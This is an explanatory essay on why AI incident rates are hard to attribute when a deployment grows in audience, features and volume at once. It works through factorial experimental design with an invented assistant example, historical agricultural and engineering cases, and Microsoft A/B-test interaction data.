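# Confounded evidence when AI deployments expand along several axes at once

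## Why incidents are hard to attribute when audience, features and volume grow together

When a company expands an AI system, it usually gives more people access, adds new abilities and handles more traffic within the same few weeks. If harmful or faulty behaviour then becomes more common, the company often cannot tell from its ordinary records which change was responsible. Statisticians call this problem confounding, meaning that the effect of one change is mixed with the effects of others that happened at the same time.

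Suppose an assistant handles 1 million sessions a week and has 20 incidents. In a single launch, its developer opens it to a new group of users, adds a feature and takes on more traffic. The assistant then handles 10 million sessions a week and has 600 incidents. Both figures hold steady for many weeks, so luck does not explain the gap.

The number of incidents rose thirtyfold after the launch because the number of sessions grew tenfold and the incident rate tripled, from 20 to 60 per million sessions. At the old rate, 10 million sessions would have produced 200 incidents, so growth in volume does not explain the other 400.

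The rate could have tripled for several reasons. The new users may ask for riskier things, or the new feature may fail more often than the old ones did. Both may be harmless separately but cause problems together, because newcomers misunderstand a feature that experienced users would handle well. Heavy traffic may degrade the service, or people may be reporting more of what goes wrong. Each of these explanations fits the figures 20 and 60 exactly, as does any number of combinations. More weeks of the same data would make the two figures more precise but would not help distinguish between the explanations.

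### Incidents, exposure and rates

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the OECD, gives an official definition of an AI incident. It is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". Developers usually need a broader definition, because actual harm is rare and near misses are also informative. Here an incident is any event in which the deployed system caused or nearly caused harm, or clearly departed from its intended behaviour. For example, if an assistant prepares a payment to the wrong account, that is an incident even if the user stops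 it in time.

An incident count means little without the exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Dividing incidents by exposure gives the incident rate. In *Epidemiology is about disease in populations*, Ahlbom (2020) treats this step as the core of epidemiology, which relates cases to a source population over time, and complains that mismatches between numerator and denominator "appear again and again".

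The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes crash reports for automated vehicles but warns that it has not adjusted them for the number of vehicles or the miles driven, because the manufacturers hold those figures. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, has urged NHTSA to require standard reporting of mileage. Adjusting for mileage can reverse the conclusion drawn from raw counts. Crashes involving the robotaxi company Waymo tripled in Los Angeles as its fleet grew, but its crashes per mile fell, according to Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*.

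The incident rate also depends on the unit of exposure. If a new feature leads the assistant to take three actions per session instead of one, the rate per session could triple while the rate per action stayed the same. Both rates would be correct, but a team might choose a different repair depending on which one it used.

### The axes of expansion

A deployment can expand along several axes, including audience, features and volume. Audience is the set of people who use it. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), Waymo carried nearly 150,000 riders from an interest list in Dallas between February and August 2026, then let anyone in the city hail a car. That step did not include freeway trips, and Waymo still had to test on the city's freeways without a driver, so it did not add new riders and a new kind of road at the same time.

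Features are what the system can do, including how much it can do on its own. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a new way for the company's agents to pay for things, with a security check on every purchase. In November OpenAI offered it only to US subscribers on the expensive Pro plan, through "dots", its assistants that carry out tasks for users.

Volume is how much use the system gets. A robotaxi fleet that adds cars on the same streets, for the same sort of riders, grows mainly in volume.

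Such clean cases are uncommon because growth along one axis tends to cause growth along the others. A new audience adds traffic, and a useful feature attracts people who had no reason to try the product before. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo putting more cars into a growing number of US cities, 15 so far, where they keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for. Each new city adds cars, riders and unfamiliar streets at the same time.

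OpenAI's expansion of dots on December 2, 2026 was a large bundle, a set of changes made so close together that no comparison can separate their effects. Until then, OpenAI had reserved dots on personal accounts mainly for the $100-a-month Pro plan. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company extended them to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and released a redesigned mobile app the same day. OpenAI had also begun sending some tasks to cheaper models in November, and had released two new models two weeks before the expansion. Ortiz (2026) adds in *Dots opens up* that Plus subscribers in the US also got the payment feature, and that dots could now sign in to websites with stored passwords. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists dots as on by default for Enterprise customers.

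None of these accounts mentions a rise in incidents. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI first tried dots with selected Plus subscribers in November. If incidents did rise in December, the obvious comparisons would still be poor evidence of the cause. American Plus subscribers have the payment feature and European ones do not, but the two groups also differ in language, law and shopping habits. Pro subscribers had the new models two weeks before the wider release, which helps only if incidents are frequent enough to show up in that time.

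OpenAI bundled the changes for an ordinary commercial reason. Dots need a lot of computing power, and OpenAI credits more efficient models with making the wider release possible. The wider release therefore depended partly on the change of models, and a developer in that position cannot easily make the two changes separately.

### Counting what a bundled launch leaves unknown

If each axis has just two settings (old or new audience, old or new features, low or high volume), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or cells, each with its own incident rate.

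| Audience | Features | Volume | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Low | 20 |
| New | Old | Low | Unknown |
| Old | New | Low | Unknown |
| Old | Old | High | Unknown |
| New | New | Low | Unknown |
| New | Old | High | Unknown |
| Old | New | High | Unknown |
| New | New | High | 60 |

Eight rates can be broken down into one baseline and seven effects. ReliaWiki's *Two Level Factorial Experiments* lists the effects for any experiment with three factors at two levels each: three main effects, three interactions between pairs of factors, and one interaction among all three. A main effect is the average effect of one change across the settings of the others. An interaction is how much the effect of one change depends on whether another is present.

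Rocke (2025), in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, works through an experiment with eight runs and three factors, T (temperature), C and K. With every factor at its starting level, the output is 60. Raising the temperature alone adds 12, but raising it after K has changed adds 31. The difference, 19, is the interaction between T and K. Averaged over all four combinations of C and K, raising the temperature adds 23, which is its main effect.

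If the experimenter had made only two of the eight runs, one with everything at its starting level and one with everything changed, the outputs would have been 60 and 80. The difference of 20 is the sum of seven terms, 12 − 6 − 8 + 2 + 19 − 1 + 2, and nobody could work out the individual terms from that total. The experimenter would not learn that the largest term is an interaction, or that changing K alone makes the output worse.

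A bundled launch is that two-run experiment. In the running example the rate rose by 40 per million, so

40 = a + f + v + af + av + fv + afv

where a, f and v are the effects of changing the audience, features or volume alone, the paired letters are the two-way interactions, and afv is the three-way one. This is one equation with seven unknowns. Assuming that volume has no effect on the rate removes four of them, and the developer still has three unknowns, with only two of the four underlying rates for audience and feature in view.

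All this assumes that the developer has only weekly totals. With logs that separate old users from new ones, the developer could fill in part of the table, because old users with the new feature are a separate cell.

Engineers sometimes accept limited confounding on purpose. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* defines confounding in a designed experiment as losing the ability to estimate some of the effects, and explains that this is the trade-off for making fewer runs. The experimenter chooses which effects to mix and assumes that the ones mixed in are small. A launch that changes everything at once mixes effects without anyone choosing which ones.

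The usual statistical corrections do not help much either. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a doctor who tends to give one of two treatments to sicker patients, so the treatments look different even if they work equally well. An analyst who knows how the doctor chose and has data on the patients' health can make a fair comparison, because some patients of each kind got each treatment. After a fully bundled launch, every new user may have the new feature, so the analyst has no new users without it for comparison.

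### Three questions about cause

Attribution means assigning an incident, or a rise in the incident rate, to a particular change or combination of changes. People ask "what caused it?" when they want to know why a single incident happened, why the rate rose, or how best to lower it. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

**What caused this incident?** Dawid and Musio discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court asked whether the drug can cause diabetes at all, and then whether it had done so in particular women. It allowed that general causation might be arguable at the highest dose, but found causation unproven for both of the women whose cases it examined closely. In a case like this, everyone knows that the patient took the drug and fell ill, but nobody can observe whether she would have fallen ill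 without it.

Rates set a minimum for the probability that an exposure caused a given case. If the exposure multiplies the risk by RR, that minimum is 1 − 1/RR. In the running example, if the launch alone tripled the rate, the chance that it caused a given one of the 600 incidents is at least two thirds, which is the 400 excess incidents divided by 600. The chance could be higher because the launch may also have prevented some incidents that the old service would have had, in which case it caused more than 400 new ones.

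The bound depends on what the launch is compared with. Here the comparison is the same 10 million sessions at the old rate. Without the launch, most of those sessions would not have taken place, and the week would have had 20 incidents. The two-thirds bound also applies only to the launch as a whole. The developer has no risk ratio for the new feature by itself, so the probability that the feature caused a given incident could be anywhere from zero to one. Better statistics would narrow that range, but *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that even the best possible data on a cause's general effects leave some uncertainty about a single case.

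Logs and transcripts can be more useful than incident rates for working out what caused an incident, if somebody keeps them. The OECD's reporting form has 29 fields, including one for whether the AI system was a direct cause, a contributing factor or something else. But the fields for the system's version, breadth of deployment and level of autonomy are optional, and there is no field for the amount of use or for recent changes, so a complete report could leave out everything needed to connect an incident to a launch.

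Finding out what raised the incident rate takes a comparison between cells, because it is a question about groups of sessions. According to *Historical perspective*, the epidemiologist Syme taught students to separate why one group has more disease than another from why one person in a group falls ill. Suppose that reviewers read all 600 incident reports and find an ambiguous request behind most of them. They may be right about every incident, but if ambiguous requests are no more common than before the launch, they do not by themselves explain why the rate tripled.

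*Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010) calls this sort of question reverse causal inference, which starts from an outcome and looks for its causes. Forward inference, which starts from a chosen action and measures its effects, is easier, so researchers often turn a reverse question into several forward ones. For the assistant, they might ask how the feature changes the incident rate among the original users, and how adding new users changes the rate when the feature is off.

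The change that would reduce incidents now need not involve whatever increased them. *Educational note* quotes a 1957 definition on which a factor causes a disease if reducing exposure to the factor reduces the disease. It also describes a later model in which several component causes do harm only in combination. If incidents happen only when new users meet the new feature, either withdrawing the feature or keeping new users away from it would work. A clearer confirmation screen might work better than either, even though the launch did not change the old screen. Even a perfect history of the launch would not show whether a remedy works, so the developer has to try it on part of the current service.

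### What a wrong answer costs

Withdrawing a feature is a blunt remedy. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in. Nothing suggests that Waymo misidentified the cause, but the pause still affected riders everywhere it offered those rides.

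If the assistant's developer withdraws a harmless feature, users lose something useful and the 600 incidents a week continue. If the developer instead blames the new users for incidents the feature caused, it keeps the feature, perhaps improves the instructions for beginners, and extends the feature to other products. If use then grows to 20 million sessions and the incident rate stays the same, there would be 1,200 incidents a week.

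Either mistake can take a while to discover. Suppose removing the harmless feature drives away half the traffic. Weekly incidents fall from 600 to 300, which makes the withdrawal look like a success even though the rate is still 60 per million.

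## Changing one thing at a time or testing combinations

The developer has only the first and last of the assistant's incident rates, 20 and 60 per million sessions, and needs the ones in between. Leave volume aside for now and assume that it has no effect on the rate. Suppose the four remaining cells have these true rates:

| Incidents per million sessions | Old features | New feature |
|---|---|---|
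| Old audience | 20 | 30 |
| New audience | 24 | 60 |

For simplicity, the example treats all the sessions after the launch as coming from the new audience.

New users have slightly more incidents than old users did, and the feature adds some incidents even among people who know the assistant well. Neither effect alone comes close to tripling the rate. Most of the rise appears only when new users have the new feature. Whether the developer discovers this depends on which combinations of users and features it tests.

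### Measuring the interaction

The new audience alone adds 4 incidents per million and the feature alone adds 10. If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both changes would be 20 + 4 + 10 = 34. It is 60, so the interaction is

60 − 24 − 30 + 20 = 26 per million.

The feature adds 36 incidents per million sessions among new users and 10 among old ones. The difference of 26 is the interaction between the feature and the new audience. Comparing the new audience's effect with the feature (30) and without it (4) gives the same figure. At 10 million sessions a week, the interaction accounts for 260 of the 600 incidents.

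One could also expect the effects to multiply. The new audience multiplies the rate by 1.2 and the feature multiplies it by 1.5, so together they should multiply it by 1.8, from 20 to 36. The actual rate is 1.67 times that. Whether the separate effects are added or multiplied, the two changes do far more harm together than those effects would suggest.

The choice of scale makes little difference in this case, but in others it can determine whether there is an interaction. If new users made twice as many risky requests and the feature mishandled risky requests three times as often, the four rates might be 20, 40, 60 and 120 incidents per million. On the multiplicative scale there is no interaction, because the combined rate is six times the baseline, as expected from 2 × 3. On the additive scale the expected combined rate is 80 (20 + 20 + 40), which leaves 40 incidents per million unexplained.

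The data cannot show which scale is right. In *Complex Experiments*, an early account of how to test several factors together, Yates (1935) warned that the additive rule is "provisionally imposed by the statistician", though he thought it described crop yields well. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, reports that R. A. Fisher, who did most to develop these methods, also tried a multiplicative model in 1923.

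The additive scale is usually more useful for deciding whether to give new users the feature, because it measures the extra incidents. The multiplicative scale may be better for predicting what will happen with another audience, if the changes actually multiply risks. If a developer publishes all four rates, readers can do either calculation.

Some engineers have argued that interactions are an artefact of the measurement scale and that a suitable transformation will remove them. Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, answered with an experiment on breeding rabbits. An empty hutch produces no rabbits, and neither does a hutch with only a doe or only a buck. A hutch with both produces eight. No transformation can make those four results additive, because each animal alone has no effect on any scale.

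The assistant's rates are a less extreme case. Replacing each rate with one over its square would raise the prediction for both changes to about 54, close to the actual 60. But the developer has to deal with incidents, and their inverse squares have no practical use.

### One factor at a time

A one-factor-at-a-time design changes one factor at each step and holds the rest fixed. Many people learn this as a basic rule of science, and it solves the problem of the bundled launch because each comparison involves only one change.

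One way to follow the rule is to run separate trials, each starting from the original service. The developer admits some new users without the feature and measures 24 incidents per million sessions. It then gives the feature to some old users and measures 30. Both results look reassuring. Adding the two effects, the developer expects 34 incidents per million, or 340 a week at 10 million sessions, but the actual number is 600. Both trials were accurate, but neither included new users with the new feature.

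The same thing happens in computing research. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) discusses two rules for choosing which job a server should do next. Suppose one rule is better only when the load is heavy and a few jobs are much longer than the rest. A researcher will see no advantage by varying the load while keeping job lengths similar, or by varying job lengths while keeping the load light.

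Yates described how changing one thing at a time goes wrong in an organisation. Suppose a country takes up a new crop, as England had recently done with sugar beet. One experimenter looks for the best variety and another looks for the best fertiliser. The fertiliser experimenter has to pick a variety to work with. Three years later, the variety experimenter reports that a different variety is much better, and nobody knows whether the fertiliser results apply to it. The fertiliser experimenter can reply that the variety trials used the wrong fertiliser. A company could easily have the same problem if one team tests new features on existing customers while another tests new markets with the existing product.

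The other common approach is to widen the service in steps, keeping each change before adding the next. This does test both changes together, but the share of the rise credited to each depends on which came first.

| Order of changes | Rate at each stage | Credited to the audience | Credited to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience, then feature | 20, 24, 60 | 4 | 36 |
| Feature, then audience | 20, 30, 60 | 30 | 10 |

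The subtractions are all correct. The feature adds 36 per million among new users and 10 among old ones, but each order of launch reveals only one of those figures. In either order, the record seems to support putting most of the blame on the team that launches second. A developer that admits the new users first will probably conclude that the feature is dangerous, while one that releases the feature first will probably blame the new users.

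Yates analysed a fertiliser experiment on peas that shows the same pattern in real data. Six plots without nitrogen or potash yielded 317.3 pounds in total, six with nitrogen alone yielded 365.1, six with potash alone yielded 307.5, and six with both yielded 327.1. Nitrogen therefore added 47.8 pounds on plots without potash but only 19.6 on plots with it. Yates observed that, if these yields were right, someone who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have wrongly dismissed its benefit as trivial. But the interaction was not statistically significant, so he recommended using the average effect of nitrogen, 33.7 pounds, unless further experiments showed the same interaction.

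Another weakness of stepwise widening is that each step happens at a different time. If people start using the assistant for riskier work in the same month that a new feature arrives, evaluators will attribute the effects of both changes to the feature. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, list among the standard objections to such plans that they practically rule out randomisation, so trends over time can bias the results.

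### The full factorial design

A factorial design tests factors in combination, and a full factorial design tests every possible combination. For audience and features, that means running all four combinations over the same period.

The developer can randomly choose which sessions or users get the feature, but it cannot turn an existing user into a new one. The lecture notes *Multi-Factor Experiments* distinguish between treatments, which the experimenter assigns, and blocking variables, such as the type of person, which the experimenter may only be able to record. If the developer randomly assigns the feature within each audience, it can measure the feature's effect in both and compare the two effects. A difference in outcomes between the audiences may reflect anything else that distinguishes them, such as language or the kind of work they do. The developer can get somewhat better evidence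 on the cause of that difference by randomly choosing which people on a waiting list, or which regions, to admit first.

A factorial design usually needs fewer observations than separate trials to estimate the main effects, even though it tests more cells. Suppose the developer wants 2 million sessions on each side of the comparison for each change. Separate trials would take 6 million sessions, with 2 million each for the original service, the new audience and the new feature. A factorial design would take only 4 million, with 1 million in each of its four cells. To find the main effect of the feature, the developer compares the 2 million sessions that had it with the 2 million that did not. It then sorts the same 4 million sessions by audience to find the main effect of the audience, so each session is, as Yates said of plots, "used twice over".

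Testing combinations saves more observations as the number of factors grows. For *k* factors with two settings each, separate trials with a shared baseline need (*k* + 1)/2 times as many observations as testing all combinations to reach the same precision. That is 1.5 times as many for two factors, twice as many for three and four times as many for seven. The formula assumes that results are equally variable in every cell. Incident counts vary more where they are higher, so the formula is only approximate for the assistant.

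In the example, the main effect of the feature is the average of 10 and 36, which is 23 per million. The main effect of the new audience is the average of 4 and 30, which is 17. The two add up to 40, the whole rise. Yates also halved the interaction by convention, which would turn 26 into 13 and give it the same standard error as the main effects. Without the halving, its standard error is twice theirs.

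A main effect can be misleading when the interaction is large. In this example, the feature adds 36 incidents per million for new users and 10 for old users, so the average of 23 is wrong for both groups. *Multi-Factor Experiments* explains that such an average is fine if the groups appear in the experiment in the same proportions as in the population. This experiment weighted old and new users equally. If new users eventually supply nine sessions in ten, the feature will add 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 10 = 33.4 incidents per million.

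The developer would do better to report the feature's effect in each audience separately, but the factorial design then loses much of its efficiency. Each of those effects is estimated from only half the sessions, and Yates gives its standard error as √2 times that of the main effect. Separate trials with 6 million sessions would measure the feature's effect on old users more precisely than the factorial design with 4 million. Yates accepted this loss because the experimenter had at least avoided a false conclusion about other users.

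The developer should also decide how to analyse the results before seeing them. Analysts often test for an interaction and drop it from the analysis if they find none. According to the lecture notes, this makes the final results look more certain than they are, because slightly different data would have led the analyst to choose a different model. The notes recommend deciding in advance whether to include the interaction. The assistant's developer has an obvious reason to include it, since newcomers may misunderstand the feature.

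A more practical objection is that testing the most dangerous cell means putting people in it, but a full launch would expose far more people to the same risk. Giving the feature to new users for 100,000 sessions would cause about 6 incidents, compared with 600 a week after the full launch. Six incidents are too few to distinguish a rate of 60 per million sessions from one of 34, so the trial would have to be larger, though still much smaller than the launch.

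### Fisher's argument and the SKF bearings

In 1926 Sir John Russell, director of the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, published advice on field experiments. Speed quotes his rule that "only one question should be asked at a time". Fisher, who worked for Russell, rejected the rule the same year in *The arrangement of field experiments*. In a passage that Yates reproduces, Fisher called it "wholly mistaken" and recommended putting a carefully planned questionnaire to Nature, because "if we ask her a single question, she will often refuse to answer" until the experimenter has raised some other topic.

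The essay was an argument from principle. Speed notes that Fisher could not yet have pointed to a single experiment successfully designed and analysed in the way it recommended. Eight years later, drawing on experience at Rothamsted, Fisher (1934), in *The Contributions of Rothamsted to the Development of the Science of Statistics*, described an experiment with 48 combinations of treatments, each repeated three times, for a total of 144 plots. All 144 plots help to answer every question about a single treatment, whereas three separate experiments would have had only 48 plots for each question. The combined experiment also shows how the effect of each treatment changes when the others are present.

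Fisher added that testing each treatment under a variety of conditions gives the results "a much wider inductive basis". According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a history of the method, Fisher elsewhere called this the most important of the method's three advantages. This matters to a company that is about to expand again, because if a feature adds about 10 incidents per million in each of several very different audiences, it will probably add about 10 in the next one too. Even a large trial in a single audience gives much weaker grounds for expecting that.

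Box gives an example from SKF, then the world's largest maker of rolling bearings. Christer Hellstrand, who worked there, ran a full factorial experiment to test how three factors, each at two levels, affected how long a standard ball bearing lasted. The factors were the heat treatment of the inner ring, the design of the cage that holds the balls apart, and the osculation of the outer ring, meaning how closely its groove fits the curve of the balls.

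The cage design made little difference, which contradicted what people in the trade believed and led to considerable savings. Hellstrand could then average over the two cage designs, leaving a table of four cells for heat treatment and osculation. Changing both together increased the life of the bearing fivefold, and the pattern closely resembled the one for the rabbits. Box reports that this and similar experiments saved tens of millions of dollars.

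Manufacturers had been making such bearings for decades without noticing the interaction. Box thinks this was probably because most engineers changed one factor at a time, though that is a guess. Box chose the case because it was striking, so it is weak evidence about how often interactions this large occur. But it does show that one can go unnoticed for years in a product that many competent people are trying to improve. Box also stresses that the discovery needed little statistics, because the engineers could see the interaction by looking at the eight results together.

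Researchers can use the same method on AI systems. A prompt for a language model may include examples, counter-examples and a request to work step by step, and the effect of each may depend on the others. *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* recommends testing these elements in combination for that reason, and because it takes fewer runs than testing them one at a time.

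### Fractional designs and aliasing

Each added two-setting factor doubles the number of cells. Ten factors need 1,024 cells, so experimenters often test only a chosen subset, called a fractional factorial design. This design deliberately confounds some effects, which is easiest to see by adding volume back to the example.

Suppose the developer can afford only four of the eight cells for audience, features and volume. It tries each change alone, and then all three together. Volume still has no real effect on the rate, so the results are these:

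| Audience | Features | Volume | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Old | Low | 24 |
| Old | New | Low | 30 |
| Old | Old | High | 20 |
| New | New | High | 60 |

Under this plan, heavy traffic seems to add 13 incidents per million, although it adds none. The developer estimates the main effect of volume by subtracting the average of the low-volume cells, 27, from the average of the high-volume cells, 40. The plan looks sensible because each setting of each factor appears twice and each pair of settings appears once.

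In each high-volume cell, the audience and the features are either both old or both new, while in each low-volume cell one is old and the other new. Subtracting the low-volume average from the high-volume average therefore also gives half the interaction between audience and features, (60 + 20 − 24 − 30)/2 = 13. Statisticians call this aliasing, because the same calculation estimates both effects. More sessions in these four cells would measure the 13 more precisely but wouldn't separate the effect of volume from the interaction.

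The other two main effects have aliases too. The design cannot separate the audience effect from the feature-volume interaction, or the feature effect from the audience-volume interaction. Here the estimates for audience and feature, 17 and 23, happen to be right because volume does not interact with either, but the developer cannot tell that from the table.

The other four cells would give the opposite error. Their rates are 20 for the original service, 60 for the new audience and new feature together at low volume, 24 for the new audience at high volume, and 30 for the new feature at high volume. In these cells, high volume seems to reduce the rate by 13. The two errors cancel only when the developer uses all eight cells, which give the true effect of volume, zero.

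The launch record helps a little, because the developer already knows the rate for the original service. Without interactions, the apparent effects of 17, 23 and 13 would imply an original rate of 7 per million, whereas the actual rate was 20. So some of the factors interact, but any of the three pairs could be responsible, and so could all three together.

If the developer has good independent evidence that volume makes no difference, it can attribute the 13 to the interaction of audience and features. The same four numbers then support a different conclusion because of an assumption the experiment did not test. A developer that mainly wants to know about audience and features can instead hold volume fixed and use its four cells to test every combination of the two. It would learn nothing about volume, but it would not mistake an interaction for a volume effect.

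Experimenters who choose a fractional design usually understand this, but people who read the results later may not. Fisher described a related technique in field trials, deliberately mixing an unimportant interaction with differences in the soil to measure other things more precisely. He warned that later workers, unaware of the limitation, had been tempted to draw conclusions about the comparisons the experimenter had given up. A developer that tests only a fraction of the cells therefore needs to record, along with the results, which effects it cannot tell apart.

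### When one change at a time works well

Changing one factor at a time still has sensible defenders. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* calls it the right starting point for a researcher with many parameters and little time, since it quickly shows where the interesting behaviour is. When effects are large compared with random error, the extra precision of a factorial design matters less, because a single comparison is enough to see them. The experimenter can also decide what to try next after every run.

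According to Frey and colleagues, the statistician Cuthbert Daniel proposed in *One-at-a-time plans* (1973) that experimenters should use such plans only when the effects are at least four times the standard deviation of the random error. If incidents occur independently, a trial of 1 million sessions at the original rate would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 incidents, so an effect would have to be about 18 per million to meet Daniel's threshold. The separate effects of the new audience and the new feature, 4 and 10 per million, are both too small. But Frey and colleagues could find no validation of the rule, and set out to test when one-at-a-time plans do better.

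Frey and colleagues studied an adaptive version of changing one factor at a time. The experimenter starts from a baseline, changes one factor, and keeps the change if the result improves or reverses it if not, then moves on to the next factor. The researchers compared this method with the smallest suitable fractional designs, which, like the four-cell plan above, cannot separate main effects from interactions between pairs of factors.

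The researchers used data from 27 full factorial experiments in the engineering and scientific literature, with 66 measured outcomes. Because those experiments covered every cell, they could look up what either plan would have found. They simulated each plan 1,000 times at each of several levels of random error and scored the final settings on a scale where 0 is the average of all the cells and 100 is the best cell. The table gives the average scores with no random error and with random error as large as the effects of the factors.

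| Strength of interactions | One at a time, no error | Fractional, no error | One at a time, large error | Fractional, large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 99 | 69 | 75 |
| Moderate | 96 | 90 | 64 | 70 |
| Strong | 86 | 67 | 56 | 50 |
| Dominant | 80 | 39 | 59 | 35 |

The adaptive plan did better when random error was small, roughly less than a quarter of the effects, or when interactions made up more than a quarter of the variation. It probably does well with strong interactions, even though it cannot measure them, because it tests each new change alongside the changes it has already kept. It therefore tends to end up with settings that work well together. With a fractional design, the experimenter picks the best setting of each factor based on averages that interactions may have distorted.

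One of the 27 experiments aimed to make a ceramic coating sprayed onto metal less porous. The average porosity across the 16 cells was 6.03 per cent, and the lowest was 1.02 per cent. Without random error, the fractional design never found the best cell and always led to a porosity of 2.13 or 2.17 per cent. The adaptive plan sometimes found the best cell, and its average was 1.5 per cent. Its advantage disappeared when the random error was large.

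Frey and colleagues' measure puts interactions at about 17 per cent of the variation in the assistant's four rates, which counts as moderate. Their results may not carry over to a large launch, because none of the experiments had more than six factors. They also counted unexplained variation in the published data as interaction, and acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the strength of the interactions. Still, the evidence for the adaptive plan is good when the aim is to improve something quickly with few trials. Most of the improvement also comes in the first half of the plan, which helps if a manager is likely to cut it short.

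Finding good settings is a different aim from attribution. Frey and colleagues measured how good the final settings were, and they acknowledge that the adaptive plan is less statistically efficient and explains less about why things improved. Suppose the developer uses the plan to reduce incidents, starting from the original service. The developer admits the new users, sees the rate rise from 20 to 24 and reverses the change. The developer then releases the feature to old users, sees the rate rise to 30 and reverses that too. The developer has now found the safest of the four cells but does not know that the two changes together would produce a rate of 60.

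After the launch, the same plan would be a good way to handle the emergency. If the developer switches the feature off, the rate falls from 60 to 24 incidents per million, and weekly incidents fall from 600 to 240 at the same traffic. The developer would have good reason to keep the feature off, and would probably record it as the cause of 36 incidents per million. If the developer had gone back to the old audience first, the rate would have fallen to 30, and the developer would have attributed 30 per million to the new users instead.

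## How often changes interact in practice

The assistant is an invented example with a large interaction built into it. If such interactions are rare in real products, a developer can judge most changes separately, without testing them together. Many professional experimenters believe roughly this and have data to support it. Their data are good evidence about ordinary product performance but weaker evidence about AI incidents.

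### Published factorial experiments

In *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (2006), an MIT thesis that Frey supervised, Li collected 46 full factorial experiments from journals and textbooks, mostly in manufacturing, materials and chemical engineering. Nearly all had three or four factors, and some measured several outcomes, which gave 113 sets of results. Li counted an effect as active if it clearly stood out from the other effects in the same experiment.

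| Type of effect | Possible effects | Active effects | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 170 | 41% |
| Two-factor interactions | 569 | 63 | 11% |
| Three-factor interactions | 383 | 26 | 6.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 141 | 4 | 2.8% |

Li measured three rules of thumb that experimenters had long relied on. Effect sparsity means that only a few of the possible effects matter. Effect hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones. In these experiments, the median main effect was about four times the size of the median two-factor interaction. Effect heredity means that factors with main effects are more likely to interact. A two-factor interaction was active in 33 per cent of cases when both factors had active main effects, 4.5 per cent when only one did, and 0.48 per cent when neither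 did.

Li advised caution with all three rules. Many interactions were larger than the median main effect, and an 11 per cent chance for each pair makes at least one interaction likely when there are many pairs. Li concluded that a system with four factors is more likely than not to have an active interaction. For three factors, such as audience, features and volume, the same percentages give a chance of about one in three, assuming that interactions occur independently.

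The heredity figures are based on Li's main effects, which are averages over every cell, including the cells with both changes. A change can therefore have a large main effect even if it does little alone. In Box's rabbit experiment, neither animal has any effect alone, yet each has a main effect of four rabbits. The assistant's new audience and new feature add 4 and 10 incidents per million separately, but their main effects are 17 and 23. A developer who has only tested two changes separately does not know their main effects, and so cannot conclude from two small results that the chance of an interaction is 0.48 per cent.

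Li also found that most of the active two-factor interactions were synergistic, meaning that when experimenters set two factors to increase an outcome, the interaction usually increased it further. If incidents follow the same pattern, two changes that each raise the incident rate will usually raise it by more together than the sum of their separate effects. Switching to a multiplicative scale does not reliably remove interactions. In an experiment on drag in clutches, taking logarithms raised the number of active two-factor interactions from 9 to 12, out of a possible 21.

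The percentages may be too high, as Li warned. Engineers often run a full factorial experiment only after a cheaper screening experiment has eliminated the factors that do nothing, so the remaining factors are more likely to have effects of every kind. A fair estimate would require full factorial experiments on randomly chosen systems, which would be expensive.

### Overlapping tests on websites

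Companies with large websites run hundreds of A/B tests at once. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives some users a new version of something and compares them with users who keep the old one. If it assigns users to each test independently, any two tests that reach the same users form a small factorial experiment, and analysts can check afterwards whether the two changes interact.

Microsoft's 2023 post *A/B Interactions: A Call to Relax* describes a search for interactions between tests in four major products, each running hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For one day in each product, the analysts took every pair of tests and every metric, and checked whether the effect of one test depended on which version of the other the user had. They corrected for the fact that some of the hundreds of thousands of comparisons would look significant by chance. They found no interactions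 in three of the products, and in the fourth they found them in 1 in 50,000 combinations of test pair and metric. None of those interactions involved a change that significantly helped one group of users and significantly harmed the other.

Microsoft acknowledges that the analysts could have missed small interactions, such as an effect of 10 per cent in one group and 11 per cent in the other. It argues that this rarely matters, because most teams only need to know whether a change makes the product better or worse.

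Microsoft's figure of one in 50,000 is far below Li's 11 per cent, but the two counts covered different things. Engineers choose the factors in a factorial experiment because they expect all of them to affect the same outcome. Most pairs of tests at Microsoft were probably unrelated, and many of the changes may hardly have affected the metric. Microsoft also used a much stricter threshold.

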